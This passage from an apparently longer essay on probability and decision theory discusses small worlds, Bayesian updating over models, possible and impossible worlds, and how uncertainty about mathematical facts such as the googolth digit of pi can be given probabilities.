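Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. You can always "look before you leap" in a small world, because you can work out in advance the result of each act in each state, but in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

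Whether a world counts as small depends on who is reasoning about it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines this precisely for an agent with limited memory. If the world has N possible states and the agent's memory has M, the world is small when N/M is small. In a big world, the agent sometimes does best by completely ignoring some states and concentrating on the others, but this is never best in a small world. An agent with partial models may therefore be using its limited memory well.

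Economists have also criticized Savage for assuming that the list of events is exhaustive. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports that this is less of a problem for models of "unawareness", because they focus on an agent's subjective state space, the set of states as the agent sees it.

### Putting probabilities on models

Suppose an agent has a list of models, no two of which can both be right, and assumes that one of them is. Its probability for an event *A* is then a weighted average:

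P(*A*) = Σ*_M* P(*M*) · P(*A* given *M*)

Here P(*M*) is the agent's credence in model *M*, and P(*A* given *M*) is the probability of *A* according to that model. When the agent observes some data *D*, Bayes' rule gives its new credence in each model:

P(*M* given *D*) = P(*M*) · P(*D* given *M*) / P(*D*)

Take an agent who thinks a coin is either fair, with credence 0.8, or two-headed, with credence 0.2. It sees three tosses, all heads.

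1. The fair model gives three heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Multiplied by 0.8, this is 0.1.
2. The two-headed model gives three heads a probability of 1. Multiplied by 0.2, this is 0.2.
3. The total, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, is the probability that the agent gave to three heads before the tosses.
4. The new credence in the fair model is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, and in the two-headed model it is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3.
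5. The probability of another head is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

| Heads seen so far | Credence in "fair" | Credence in "two-headed" | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

A single tail would reduce the credence in the two-headed model to 0 and the probability of heads on the next toss to 1/2.

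The 5/6 combines uncertainty about which model is right with the chance of heads inside the fair model. These two kinds of uncertainty respond differently to evidence, even when they give the same probability. Suppose Ann knows that her coin is fair. Bob knows that his coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and he gives each model a credence of one half. Both give the first toss a probability of 1/2 for heads. If it lands heads, Ann's probability of heads on the second toss is still 1/2, because she already knew the coin's chance of heads. Bob's credence in the bias towards heads rises to 0.8, so his probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

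An agent has some freedom in where to draw the line between uncertainty about which model is right and randomness within a model. *A philosophical kernel* points out that all the randomness in a model can go at the beginning, as when a programmer computes the random numbers before running a simulation. The fair model of three tosses then becomes eight deterministic models, one for each sequence of heads and tails, each with a credence of 0.8/8 = 0.1. The predictions stay the same.

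### Adding detail to a model

The fair model and the two-headed model leave out most facts about the world, including what the coin is made of. If somebody asks whether the coin is magnetic, the agent can split each model into a magnetic and a non-magnetic version. Suppose it thinks a quarter of fair coins and three quarters of two-headed coins are magnetic. After the three heads, its credence of 2/3 in "two-headed" divides into 1/2 for "two-headed and magnetic" and 1/6 for "two-headed and not magnetic". Its credence of 1/3 in "fair" divides into 1/12 for "fair and magnetic" and 1/4 for "fair and not magnetic". The parts add up to the old credences, so the probability of another head is still 5/6. But the agent can now learn from testing the coin with a magnet. If the magnet sticks, only the two magnetic models remain, and the credence in "two-headed" rises to 6/7.

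Decision theorists treat this choice of detail as part of setting up the problem. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* says that we have some flexibility in how finely we divide Savage's states. If the agent does not know what an act leads to in some state, we have divided up the problem wrongly. The description of a consequence can also leave out something uncertain. A six-egg omelette is worth more if guests are coming, and the table above leaves the guests out. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that Savage later said his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of such difficulties, particularly with the assumption that a consequence has the same value in every state.

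In the magnet example, the extra detail changed nothing until the agent used the magnet. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) attributes to Savage an ideal on which making omitted detail explicit never changes the choice, because that detail is already implicit in the agent's judgments. The paper rejects this ideal and calls such changes "a fact of life". For example, someone about to bet on the coin may remember that its owner does magic tricks and decide that 0.2 was far too low for the two-headed model. The paper's solution is to enlarge small worlds over time and accept that the choice may change.

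A drawback is that an agent might commit to one bet when it would have chosen another after more thought, and the two bets together might lose money whatever happens. The paper treats this as harmless because an agent that has committed to the first bet would not go on to take the second. That seems a fair answer for a single decision by an agent that remembers its commitments.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, gave an exact condition in the comments on shminux's post for when a rough model is compatible with a detailed one. Let *l* be a complete low-level state, such as the position and motion of every particle, and let *t*(*l*) be the state that follows it. A function *f* turns each low-level state into a high-level one, such as "the coin is in the air". For each high-level state *h*, *T*(*h*) is the set of high-level states that the rough model allows next. The models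 are compatible if, for every *l*:

*f*(*t*(*l*)) ∈ *T*(*f*(*l*))

Whatever the particles do next, the rough description of the result is one that the rough model allowed. A tossed coin that is "in the air" may land "heads" or "tails", although each exact arrangement of particles leads to only one of them. Shminux accepted this, provided that "true" is replaced by "useful".

Taylor also argued that some models have to stay rough. She described a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 1 loses one point and gives the other player nine or ten. If each player predicts the other by simulating them in full, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Shminux replied that listing worlds does not require simulating anybody. He listed four worlds, one for each pair of choices, with the points for each.

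Taylor answered that these worlds are "fairly low-fidelity", because none of them contains a complete description of the worlds that the other player is considering. She added that this must be true even for a lone agent, since otherwise each world would have to contain a description of every other. Two agents can't each have a complete copy of the other in their heads plus anything else, because each would have to be larger than the other. A computer program can avoid the size problem by referring to its own text instead of copying it, but it never finishes if it has to run the whole simulation.

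The four-world list avoids the loop only because it has no probabilities. Shminux says that assigning them requires finding out more about the players. Each player's choice may depend on how that player models the other, so assigning probabilities can bring the loop back.

### Where the list comes from

An agent can use Bayes' rule to update its credences once it has a list of models. Taylor's other objection is that shminux gives no procedure for making the list. She asked how an agent should enumerate the possible worlds, given a description of the world it is in, and said that answering this formally is an open problem. Shminux replied that he was not proposing a way to make decisions, only observing which possible worlds are better for a given observer. Taylor concluded that they were interested in different problems, since she wanted algorithms that perform well.

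The reply does not remove the difficulty, because an observer also needs a list of possible worlds. Shminux's own lists show how easy it is to make mistakes in one. He drew up a table of eight worlds for a problem about smoking and cancer, and readers found that it gave the wrong value for people with neither the disease nor its cause and that its probabilities did not add up to 1. In another problem, he warned that one world is easy to overlook because the letter the problem is about never arrives in it.

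Economists have a mechanical procedure for constructing possible worlds, which they call states. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* describes a model by Edi Karni that starts with acts and consequences and defines a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every act. Suppose people can bet that the googolth digit of π is odd or that it is even, and each bet can win or lose. There are then four states: only the bet on "odd" wins, only the bet on "even" wins, both win, or both lose. The last two could happen if the bookmaker paid out on both bets or on neither.

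The procedure lists "odd" and "even" side by side without any arithmetic, as the view requires. But it cannot supply the acts, consequences or credences.

Taylor raised the same kind of case when she asked how to construct a possible world where the thousandth digit of π is 2, although it is not. Shminux answered that until he looks up or calculates the digit, both a world where it is 2 and one where it is not are possible for him. The post is stricter at one point. It compares an outcome that cannot happen to a world where 1 = 2, and says that worlds with broken mathematics "do not usefully map onto observations". In the comments, he even allowed a world where 1 + 1 = 3, and suggested one in which every couple needs a chaperone.

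Taylor objects that the conclusions you reach in such a world depend on the order in which you draw them. If 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 = 1 + 1 = 3. But you can also replace each 1 with 1 + 1 − 1, which gives 2 = (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. Shminux replied that different people go wrong in different places, and that we call these mistakes. This explains how somebody can have a wrong digit in mind without noticing anything odd, but not what that person should conclude from the digit. Taylor suspects that logic is the wrong setting for such suppositions.

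## Outcomes of a repeatable experiment in place of worlds

Taylor's difficulty with 1 + 1 = 3 comes from having to reason about a world where the arithmetic is wrong. Ape in the coat, another LessWrong writer, argued in 2025 and 2026 that using probability doesn't require such a world, or worlds of any kind. *Probability Theory Fundamentals 102*, the series of posts that develops this proposal, aims to handle every type of uncertainty in the same way. It keeps the axioms of probability and the sample space, but the sample space consists of outcomes of something that can happen many times, such as tossing a coin.

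Ape in the coat makes two objections to possible worlds. The first is that nobody could use them. To establish that the coin could show heads, an agent would have to hold a complete world in mind, check it for contradictions, and then do the same for every other world. Each world would include irrelevant details, such as whether a stranger on another continent is wearing a blue cap. In practice, people imagine that they have done this, notice no contradiction and carry on. The second is the familiar objection that a set of consistent worlds cannot include both a world where an uncomputed digit of π is even and one where it is odd.

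The complaint about effort is the weaker one, so the case against worlds depends mostly on the digit. Commenters doubted that any philosopher asks people to picture a whole world before betting on a coin, and one defended the Bayesian ideal as a standard to approximate. An agent that considers more hypotheses and works out more consequences can expect better results, even if it never reaches the ideal. Ape in the coat replied that an ideal is welcome, but that this one doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics.

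### Trials and outcomes

A *probability experiment* is a function that assigns an outcome to every trial number:

PE: {1, 2, 3, …} → Ω

PE(*i*) is the outcome of trial *i*. The trials must be statistically independent, so the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. For a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The probability of a statement S is the share of trials in which S is true, as the number of trials grows without limit:

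P(S) = lim T(*N*)/*N* as *N* → ∞

Here T(*N*) is how many of the first *N* trials make S true. When an agent learns something, it deletes the trials that are inconsistent with what it learned. Ape in the coat illustrates this with 60 rolls of a die, of which 9 are fours, a share close to 1/6. If the agent learns that the roll is even, it keeps only the 31 even rolls, and the share of fours becomes 9/31, close to 1/3.

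This resembles frequentism, except that the trials include every case the agent knows equally much about, not only repeated tosses of one particular coin. Ape in the coat compares this to a street plan that omits what the buildings are for. The plan fits every town with that layout, including towns nobody ever built, and each added detail excludes some of them. For a coin, the trials change with the agent's knowledge as follows.

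| What the agent knows | What the trials are | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| The coin may have any bias or none | Tosses of coins of every kind | 1/2 |
| The coin is biased | Tosses of every kind of biased coin | 1/2 |
| One face is twice as likely as the other | Tosses of coins with that bias in either direction | 1/2 |
| Heads is twice as likely as tails | Tosses of coins with that bias towards heads | 2/3 |

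These are Yudkowsky's answers in frequentist terms. For the first three rows, the agent has to assume that biases towards heads and towards tails are equally common in the collection, which its ignorance alone does not guarantee.

Under this proposal, an experiment's procedure also determines its sample space. In a dialogue by Ape in the coat, Barry insists that a die never comes up six and bets Albert a thousand dollars to one on it. When a six appears, he rolls again, just as both men do when the die lands under the couch. They disagree only about what counts as a roll. Albert's procedure has six outcomes and Barry's has five, which anyone can confirm by repeating each procedure for a while.

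### The digit among other digits

Computing the googolth digit of π gives the same answer every time. In Jaynes's picture, a coin tossed in exactly the same way would also land the same way every time, but we still consider many tosses that differ in ways we cannot detect. Ape in the coat does the same with digits. The experiment includes only the digits of π that the agent knows as much about as the googolth. Half of those are odd, so the probability that the googolth digit is odd is 1/2.

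The agent knows which digit the question is about, but this approach ignores that. Ape in the coat argues that the position is irrelevant until the agent has evidence about that digit in particular. If somebody shows the agent the googolth digit, that digit no longer belongs with the unknown ones. The general advice is to use the smallest collection that still represents the agent's uncertainty, then check that nothing left out would change the answer.

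The claim that half the digits are odd is easy to test on a small sample. Of the first 50 digits after the decimal point, 30 are odd, and of the first 100, 49 are. Computers have produced trillions of digits, with odd and even very nearly balanced, but no one has proved that the share of odd digits tends to one half. The evidence also comes from computed digits, whereas the experiment contains only digits that the agent does not know. Extrapolating from one to the other is reasonable, but the googolth digit is far beyond any that a computer has reached.

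The experiment avoids logical omniscience by changing the statement. "The googolth digit is odd" is true in every trial or in none, so its probability is still 1 or 0. The statement with probability 1/2 is "the digit in this trial is odd", where each trial concerns a different digit. No trial contains false mathematics, and no axiom of probability fails. But the agent wanted to bet on the googolth digit, so it also needs a principle that it should bet on that digit as it would on an arbitrary member of the collection.

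### Outcomes that look like worlds

One commenter thought the sample space was much like a set of possible worlds, and asked why logically possible worlds couldn't be the outcomes. Ape in the coat replied that an agent can find the sample space by running a procedure and seeing what comes out, but has no such procedure for finding "all logically consistent worlds". Another commenter thought worlds were less arbitrary because they include the case where the die falls on the floor. Ape in the coat asked how this would help Albert and Barry.

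For dice, the disagreement is largely verbal, because Kripke's little possible worlds of two dice are outcomes in this sense. The two ideas differ for the googolth digit of π. "Odd" and "even" both occur as outcomes among the digits of π, but only one of them is a way the googolth digit could be.

The same commenter added that an agent can do without a sample space and assign credences directly to statements, as long as the credences obey the axioms. Ape in the coat objected that someone still has to decide which statements about a die roll to include. The axioms also allow a person to give "six" a credence of 0.

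Outcomes become harder to tell apart from worlds when the agent has to learn from a series of events. Bob's coin, for example, favours one face by 80% to 20%. If each toss is a separate trial, the tosses are independent, so he can learn nothing about the second from a first head. To get the 0.68 he found with Bayes' rule, he must treat two tosses of the same coin as a single trial. Heads comes up first in half of these trials, and both tosses are heads in 34% of them. If he deletes the trials that start with tails, both tosses are heads in 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 of those that remain.

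A commenter's story about a magician makes these trials much longer. Somebody tosses a coin 100 times to find its bias, gets a nearly even split and goes to fetch some water. Meanwhile, a magician swaps the coin for one with heads on both sides, and the next 100 tosses all land heads. The commenter asked how the person could notice that the original setup was wrong without comparing all the explanations that their picture of the world allows.

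Suppose the first hundred tosses included 48 heads. A person who assumes that all 200 tosses were of one coin will count 148 heads and give the next toss about a 74% chance of landing heads, though it is certain to land heads. The run of heads is suspicious only when there is another explanation to compare it with, because a fair coin is just as unlikely to produce any other particular sequence of 100 tosses.

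The experiment can include a coin swap if each trial is a whole session, with or without a magician. Suppose the original coin is fair, and in one session out of a billion a magician swaps it for a two-headed coin during the break. A fair coin gives 30 heads in a row about once in a billion attempts. Among sessions with 30 straight heads after the break, those with a swap are about as common as those without, and after 40 heads they are about a thousand times as common. So the method works, but each outcome now describes a coin, a magician and 200 tosses. That is a short history of part of the world, and there seems to be no reason not to call it a small possible world.

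The agent must also have thought of magicians before it started. Ape in the coat defines learning as deleting trials, and says that adding new outcomes is something else. If every session the agent considers has an honest coin, deleting trials will never lead it to the right explanation. It has to replace the experiment with a larger one, and the proposal has no rule for when to do that. An agent with a list of models has the same problem if the true model is missing from the list.

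### Which cases are similar?

Another commenter complained that digits of π are among the easiest examples of uncertainty about mathematics, because there are infinitely many of them and, before any calculation, no reason to treat one unknown digit differently from another. The commenter thought the hard parts were handling statements that refer to an agent's own reasoning and working out exactly how a calculation should change credences.

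Even statements about ordinary numbers can belong to several collections with different frequencies, and the agent's credence depends on which collection it uses. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It arises in medicine when a patient belongs to one group by age and another by family history, and the two groups have different rates of a disease. The problem is usually raised against frequentism, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability also face it. Jonathan Fuller had argued that doctors could avoid some important problems by reading probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the real problem remains, because a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations to use. Ape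 in the coat's agent has to make a similar decision, because its credences come from frequencies in a collection that it must choose.

One example is the question of whether a googol plus one is prime. This number is written as a 1, then 99 zeros, then another 1. It is odd, and its digits add up to 2, so it is not divisible by 3. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln *n* numbers near a large number *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm.

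1. For a googol, ln *n* = 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230. About 1 in 230 of all the whole numbers in that region is prime.
2. All of these primes are odd, and half of all numbers are odd. So about 1 in 115 of the odd numbers is prime, or 0.87%.
3. None of the primes is divisible by 3 either. Only a third of all numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so about 1 in 77 of these is prime, or 1.3%.

Both 0.87% and 1.3% are correct frequencies for collections that contain the number. Ape in the coat could say that the agent should use whatever it has worked out so far, so 0.87% before it adds up the digits and 1.3% afterwards. That is sensible, and it means an unfinished calculation can change the probability. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder, which raises the probability to about 1 in 61. The other primes up to 71 also leave remainders, which raises it to about 1 in 29. The next prime, 73, divides the number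 exactly, so the probability drops to 0.

Someone could have seen this without long division. School algebra shows that *x* + 1 always divides *x*²⁵ + 1. If *x* is 10,000, then *x*²⁵ + 1 is a googol plus one, so it is divisible by 10,001, which is 73 × 137. A person may know the algebra and not think of applying it here. In the instruction to collect cases about which the agent knows equally much, "knows" must therefore cover only what the agent has worked out. Otherwise the collection would contain only numbers that are not prime.

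Even then, the agent may have two collections and no way to combine them. Suppose it has tested for divisibility by 2 and 3 and has not noticed the algebra, but notices the number's form. Of the six smallest numbers written as two 1s with only zeros, if anything, between them, 11 and 101 are prime, while 1,001, 10,001, 100,001 and 1,000,001 are not. That is a frequency of one in three, though the run of failures at the end suggests a lower one. Among numbers of about the same size as a googol plus one that are not divisible by 2 or 3, the frequency is about 1 in 77. Only a googol plus one itself has both this form and this size, so there is nothing else to count. Looking for the smallest collection does not help, because neither collection contains the other. Asking whether the form would change the agent's credence does not help either, because the agent does not yet know what its credence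 should be.

The difficulty is less serious for an agent that makes many such judgments. If it gives each of 7,700 numbers of about this size, drawn at random from those not divisible by 2 or 3, a 1/77 probability of being prime, it can expect about 100 of them to be prime, even if it overlooks facts about individual numbers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues similarly about machine learning systems that make predictions about many individuals at once. Statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across all the predictions, but they cannot solve it for a single individual.

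Few cases are obviously comparable to Goldbach's conjecture. One could group it with other old conjectures in number theory that had survived extensive checking. One is Fermat's Last Theorem, which was proved after more than 350 years. Another is Euler's conjecture of 1769 that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power. It lasted almost two centuries, until a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A frequency based on so few examples would depend mainly on which conjectures somebody chose to include.

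## Worlds in which a mathematical truth is false

Ape in the coat gets a probability of one half that the googolth digit of π is odd by asking about an arbitrary digit instead. One can also keep the original question and allow more worlds. The people in the room then consider one world where the digit is odd and one where it is even, and give each a probability of one half. One of these worlds is impossible, but they cannot tell which.

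Hintikka came to accept impossible worlds thirteen years after *Knowledge and Belief*. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted in 1989), he acknowledges that omniscience looks like a grave objection to explaining knowledge with worlds, but he keeps the explanation and adds worlds to it. He writes, in a passage quoted in Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, that some worlds "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives", although logic excludes them. An agent has to be prepared for whatever it cannot rule out. If a contradiction is too deep in a description for the agent to find, the agent cannot tell that description from a consistent one. A theory that removes all inconsistent descriptions in advance therefore treats the agent as if it had already found every contradiction.

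The clause for "knows" keeps its form, but *w′* may now be impossible:

*w* ⊨ K*ₐ*φ if and only if *w′* ⊨ φ for all *w′*, possible or impossible, such that *w* R*ₐ* *w′*

Possible and impossible worlds differ in what makes a sentence true there. At a possible world, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not, and "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are. Impossible worlds need not follow these rules. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) describes a version in which each impossible world has a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if it is on the list. The list may contain both φ and "not φ", or neither.

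Suppose someone has read that 10,001 divides a googol plus one, and knows that if it does, a googol plus one is not prime, but has never drawn the conclusion. Two worlds are enough to describe this person.

| Sentence | World 1 (possible) | World 2 (impossible) | Does the person know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ: 10,001 divides a googol plus one | True | On the list | Yes |
| If φ, then ψ | True | On the list | Yes |
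| ψ: a googol plus one is not prime | True | Not on the list | No |

The earlier proof of omniscience relied on a consequence being true in every possible world where the premises are true. This still holds, but the proof no longer works because World 2 is not a possible world. Halpern and Pucella call a sentence valid if it is true at every *possible* world, so the extra worlds affect only what agents know and leave logic itself unchanged.

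David Lewis could not include impossible worlds among his universes. If a universe contained a coin that both shows heads and does not, that contradictory coin would actually exist. Treating worlds as lists of sentences avoids this problem, since anybody can write down a contradiction. Halpern and Pucella think of impossible worlds as part of an agent's own view of its situation, even though somebody else may know that they are impossible. Impossible worlds therefore suit people who already believe that an agent's possibilities are descriptions.

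### Urns that change between draws

Unlike a bare list, Veikko Rantala's *urn models*, also from 1975, offer an explanation of why someone would overlook the mistake. According to Halpern and Pucella, Hintikka argued that these models were suitable impossible worlds. In ordinary logic, "every" and "some" range over a fixed set of objects, but in an urn model this set can change depending on which objects have already come up (French 2015, *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic*).

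The idea is to read each "every" or "some" as a draw from an urn.

1. "Every ball weighs 1, 2 or 3 kilograms" takes one draw. It is true if any ball you could draw has one of these weights.
2. "For every ball there is a heavier one" takes two draws. It is true if, whichever ball you draw first, you could draw a heavier one next.
3. Put three balls in the urn, weighing 1, 2 and 3 kilograms. The sentence about the three weights is true. The sentence about heavier balls is false, because nothing in the urn is heavier than the 3-kilogram ball.
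4. Now suppose that somebody slips in a 4-kilogram ball after the first draw. The sentence about the three weights is still true, because it only concerns first draws. The sentence about heavier balls has become true as well.

In an ordinary structure, the two sentences contradict each other if there are any balls. The heavier ball you draw second is also a ball, so it too must weigh 1, 2 or 3 kilograms. But someone who draws one ball, looks at it, puts it back and starts again will never see the 4-kilogram ball. Two draws in a row can reveal that the urn changes. If the urn only changes after the twentieth draw, at least twenty-one draws in a row are needed to reveal it.

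Mathematical statements often contain many nested uses of "every" and "some", each of which corresponds to drawing a number instead of a ball. An agent that can follow only a certain number of draws cannot rule out an urn whose contents change after that many. The number of draws before the change is therefore a natural measure of how hard it is to detect the contradiction in an impossible world.

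Urns only partly solve the problem of omniscience. "Not", "and" and "if" work in the usual way inside an urn, so an agent who considers only urns still knows every logical truth that depends on those words alone, however long it is. Nobody has found a fast general method for recognising such truths. An agent who sees only as far as twenty draws also knows everything that follows within twenty draws, even if that would take a great deal of work to find out.

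### Epistemic space

David Chalmers reached a larger space of possibilities through a different problem. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. On Kripke's view, there is no possible world where Hesperus is not Phosphorus, since a thing cannot fail to be itself. Yet people did not always know that Hesperus was Phosphorus. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, Chalmers (2011) concludes that we need two spaces. One contains the ways things might *have been*, which are possible worlds in the usual sense. The other, *epistemic space*, contains the ways things *might be*, for all anyone knows before finding out anything. Chalmers calls its points *scenarios*. They are maximally specific, and knowledge consists in excluding them.

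Chalmers's main principle is that a sentence is epistemically possible if and only if it is true in some scenario, so the scenarios in the space depend on which sentences count as epistemically possible. For an ideal reasoner, he counts every sentence that reasoning without evidence from experience could never rule out, however long it went on. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" passes this test, because it took astronomy to refute it. The claim that Fermat's Last Theorem has an exception fails, because the theorem has been proved. A sentence that gives the wrong parity for the googolth digit of π also fails, so ideal epistemic space doesn't help the people in the room.

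In a note, Chalmers mentions a complication that nearly applies to the googolth digit. If, necessarily, no mind could ever take more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps, his test, which depends on what some possible thinker could work out, would no longer exclude a falsehood whose refutation takes that long. Known methods of calculating the googolth digit would need at least about that many steps. But the digit would then be open because of a limit on all possible minds, whereas the people in the room had not worked out even the fiftieth digit, which is well within that limit.

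For less than ideal reasoners, Chalmers suggests replacing "could never rule out" with a weaker standard. A sentence might count as possible unless its falsehood is obvious, or unless somebody could refute it within a fixed number of logical steps. Each standard gives a different space of scenarios, and he expects these spaces to range from the ideal one to one in which every set of sentences is a scenario.

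Deciding which sets of sentences should be the scenarios in between is much harder. If each sentence in a scenario only has to pass the test by itself, the same scenario can contain "roses are red" and "roses are not red", since both pass. If instead all conjunctions of its sentences have to pass, no scenario can contain a falsehood that only a very long argument can refute, even though that falsehood passes by itself. Chalmers credits both findings to Bjerring. He thinks the biggest open problem in the subject may be how to construct scenarios that avoid both "anything goes" and omniscience.

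### Bjerring's impossibility result

Suppose first that every set of sentences is a world. Then for any two sentences, there is a world where one is true and the other is not. The theory therefore allows someone to know that it is raining and cold without knowing that it is raining, because there is a world whose list contains "it is raining and cold" but not "it is raining". An agent like that could not reason at all. Most people miss long arguments but rarely fail to see that "raining and cold" implies "raining".

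Lewis noticed the problem in his own thinking. In a letter to the logician Graham Priest, he wrote that he could reason about subtly impossible situations, and that he dropped a supposition when it led fairly quickly to something blatantly impossible. But he did not understand what separated the subtle cases from the blatant ones.

Bjerring makes the distinction precise using single steps of reasoning. His agents know everything they could infer from what they know by applying one rule of logic once. A set of sentences is *blatantly inconsistent* if applying one rule at most once produces a sentence and its negation. Other inconsistent sets are *subtly inconsistent*. The length of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it is blatantly inconsistent. Goldbach's conjecture fits on one short line, but neither it nor its negation is blatantly inconsistent.

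The sentences "it is raining", "if it is raining, the match is off" and "the match is not off" are blatantly inconsistent. One use of modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", gives "the match is off", which contradicts the last sentence. A subtle inconsistency, which takes two uses of the rule to reach the contradiction, is "it is raining", "it is cold", "if it is raining, then if it is cold, the match is off" and "the match is not off".

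One would like the worlds to satisfy three conditions:

- **R1.** Some worlds are impossible. Otherwise the agent is omniscient.
- **R2.** No world is partial. For every sentence, the world contains either that sentence or its negation.
- **R3.** No world is blatantly impossible, meaning that no world contains a blatant inconsistency. Otherwise the agent may miss the easiest inferences.

Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds satisfies all three. The match example shows why. If a world contains the four sentences of the subtle inconsistency, then by R2 it must also contain either "if it is cold, the match is off" or the negation of that sentence. In both cases, a contradiction is one step away. If the world contains the sentence, then "the match is off" follows in one step from it and "it is cold", but the world also contains "the match is not off". If the world contains the negation,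 then "if it is cold, the match is off" follows in one step from "it is raining" and the longer conditional, which contradicts the negation.

The general proof covers the logic of "not" and "if", in terms of which one can define "and" and "or". It starts from a standard fact. A set of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions for all sentences A and B:

(i) it contains A exactly when it does not contain "not A";

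(ii) it contains "if A, then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

So an impossible world must break one of these conditions. There are three cases.

1. The world breaks (i). By R2 it cannot lack both A and "not A", so it contains both, which is already a contradiction.
2. The world contains "if A, then B" and A, but lacks B. By R2 it contains "not B". One use of modus ponens gives B.
3. The world lacks "if A, then B", although it lacks A or contains B. By R2 it contains the negation of the conditional, and it also contains "not A" or B. A conditional of this kind is false only if A is true and B is false, so one step from its negation gives both A and "not B", and one of these contradicts what the world contains.

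Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible. If we keep such worlds, the agent may miss easy inferences, but removing them leaves no impossible worlds, so the agent is omniscient again. Bjerring chose the rules so that each case takes at most one step, but he points out that the result depends little on this choice. In most systems of logic, the same three patterns take only a few steps and would count as blatant by any reasonable standard.

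The same happens with the digit. Its calculation can be written as a long proof in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. In a complete world, every line of this proof is true or false. If the axioms are true there and the last line is false, some line must be the first false one. That line isn't an axiom, so it follows in one step from lines that are true in that world, and the mistake there is blatant.

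Somebody would still have to find that line among a vast number of others. Halpern and Pucella suggest that agents often fail to see that a world is impossible because they do not look at it carefully. That weakens R3 somewhat, since it is not much of a failing for an agent to miss an easy inference between two lines it has never read. But a theory that relies on this must specify which lines the agent has looked at, and a list of worlds does not include that information.

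### Gaps, vague boundaries and effort

Bjerring thinks the most promising solution is to drop R2 and allow partial worlds. If a world leaves open whether the match is off if it is cold, then the four sentences about the match no longer produce a contradiction in one step. People's internal models are already partial, so anyone who believes that agents build their own possibilities gives up little by allowing partial worlds.

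It is then difficult to say how much a world can leave open. In one world, "it is raining and cold" might be true and everything else open, including whether it is raining. Bjerring thinks that a competent agent would rule this world out, because it would know that "it is raining" is true too. We could therefore require that whatever follows in one step from the sentences true in a world is also true in it. But the same requirement would then apply to those conclusions, and to whatever follows from them, and so on. Everything provable from the original sentences would end up true in the world, however long the proof, and the agent would know everything it could prove.

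Jago replies that the boundary between easy and hard is vague. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* (2014), he accepts that any agent who isn't omniscient must somewhere miss an easy consequence of what it knows, but argues that it is never determinate where. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. Likewise, we can never truly say of a particular line in a long proof that the agent knows it but not the next. This explains why it sounds odd to describe a sensible person as missing one particular easy step.

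The comparison with a heap works best for a person's general abilities. It is less convincing for someone who is calculating digits of π by hand and stops after line 40. That person knows line 40 but not line 41, and the boundary seems determinate.

Other accounts model the steps of reasoning. Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, in *A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019), distinguish what an agent knows now from what it could come to know in a given number of steps. Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets, in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (2021), also track the resources, such as time and memory, that each rule of inference uses, and let the agent apply a rule only if it has enough left. An agent that applies modus ponens rules out the impossible worlds where the premises are true but the conclusion is not.

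This fits the person at lunch very well. Line 41 is within easy reach, but the person has not yet made the small effort it takes. The googolth digit is out of reach because the budget would run out long before the person got to it. On these accounts, a competent reasoner can take any easy step but need not have taken them all. The drawback is that an agent can be ignorant of an obvious consequence at a particular moment, but this is surely true of people.

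### Elliott's problem with probabilities

The worlds in the digit example also need probabilities. As with possible worlds, the credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. If any combination of sentences can be true at a world, this method can produce any credences. Elliott (2017) shows how in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*. For example, four worlds are enough to represent somebody with a credence of 0.7 that the digit is odd, 0.5 that it is even, and 0.2 that 0 = 1.

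| Sentences true at the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Odd", "even" and "0 = 1" | 0.2 |
| "Odd" and "even" | 0.3 |
| "Odd" | 0.2 |
| None | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 1, and each sentence gets the intended credence. "Odd", for example, gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. The recipe would work for any other numbers from 0 to 1, so the worlds don't constrain the agent's credences. If we require complete worlds, the credences in a sentence and its negation must add up to at least 1, but they can add up to more.

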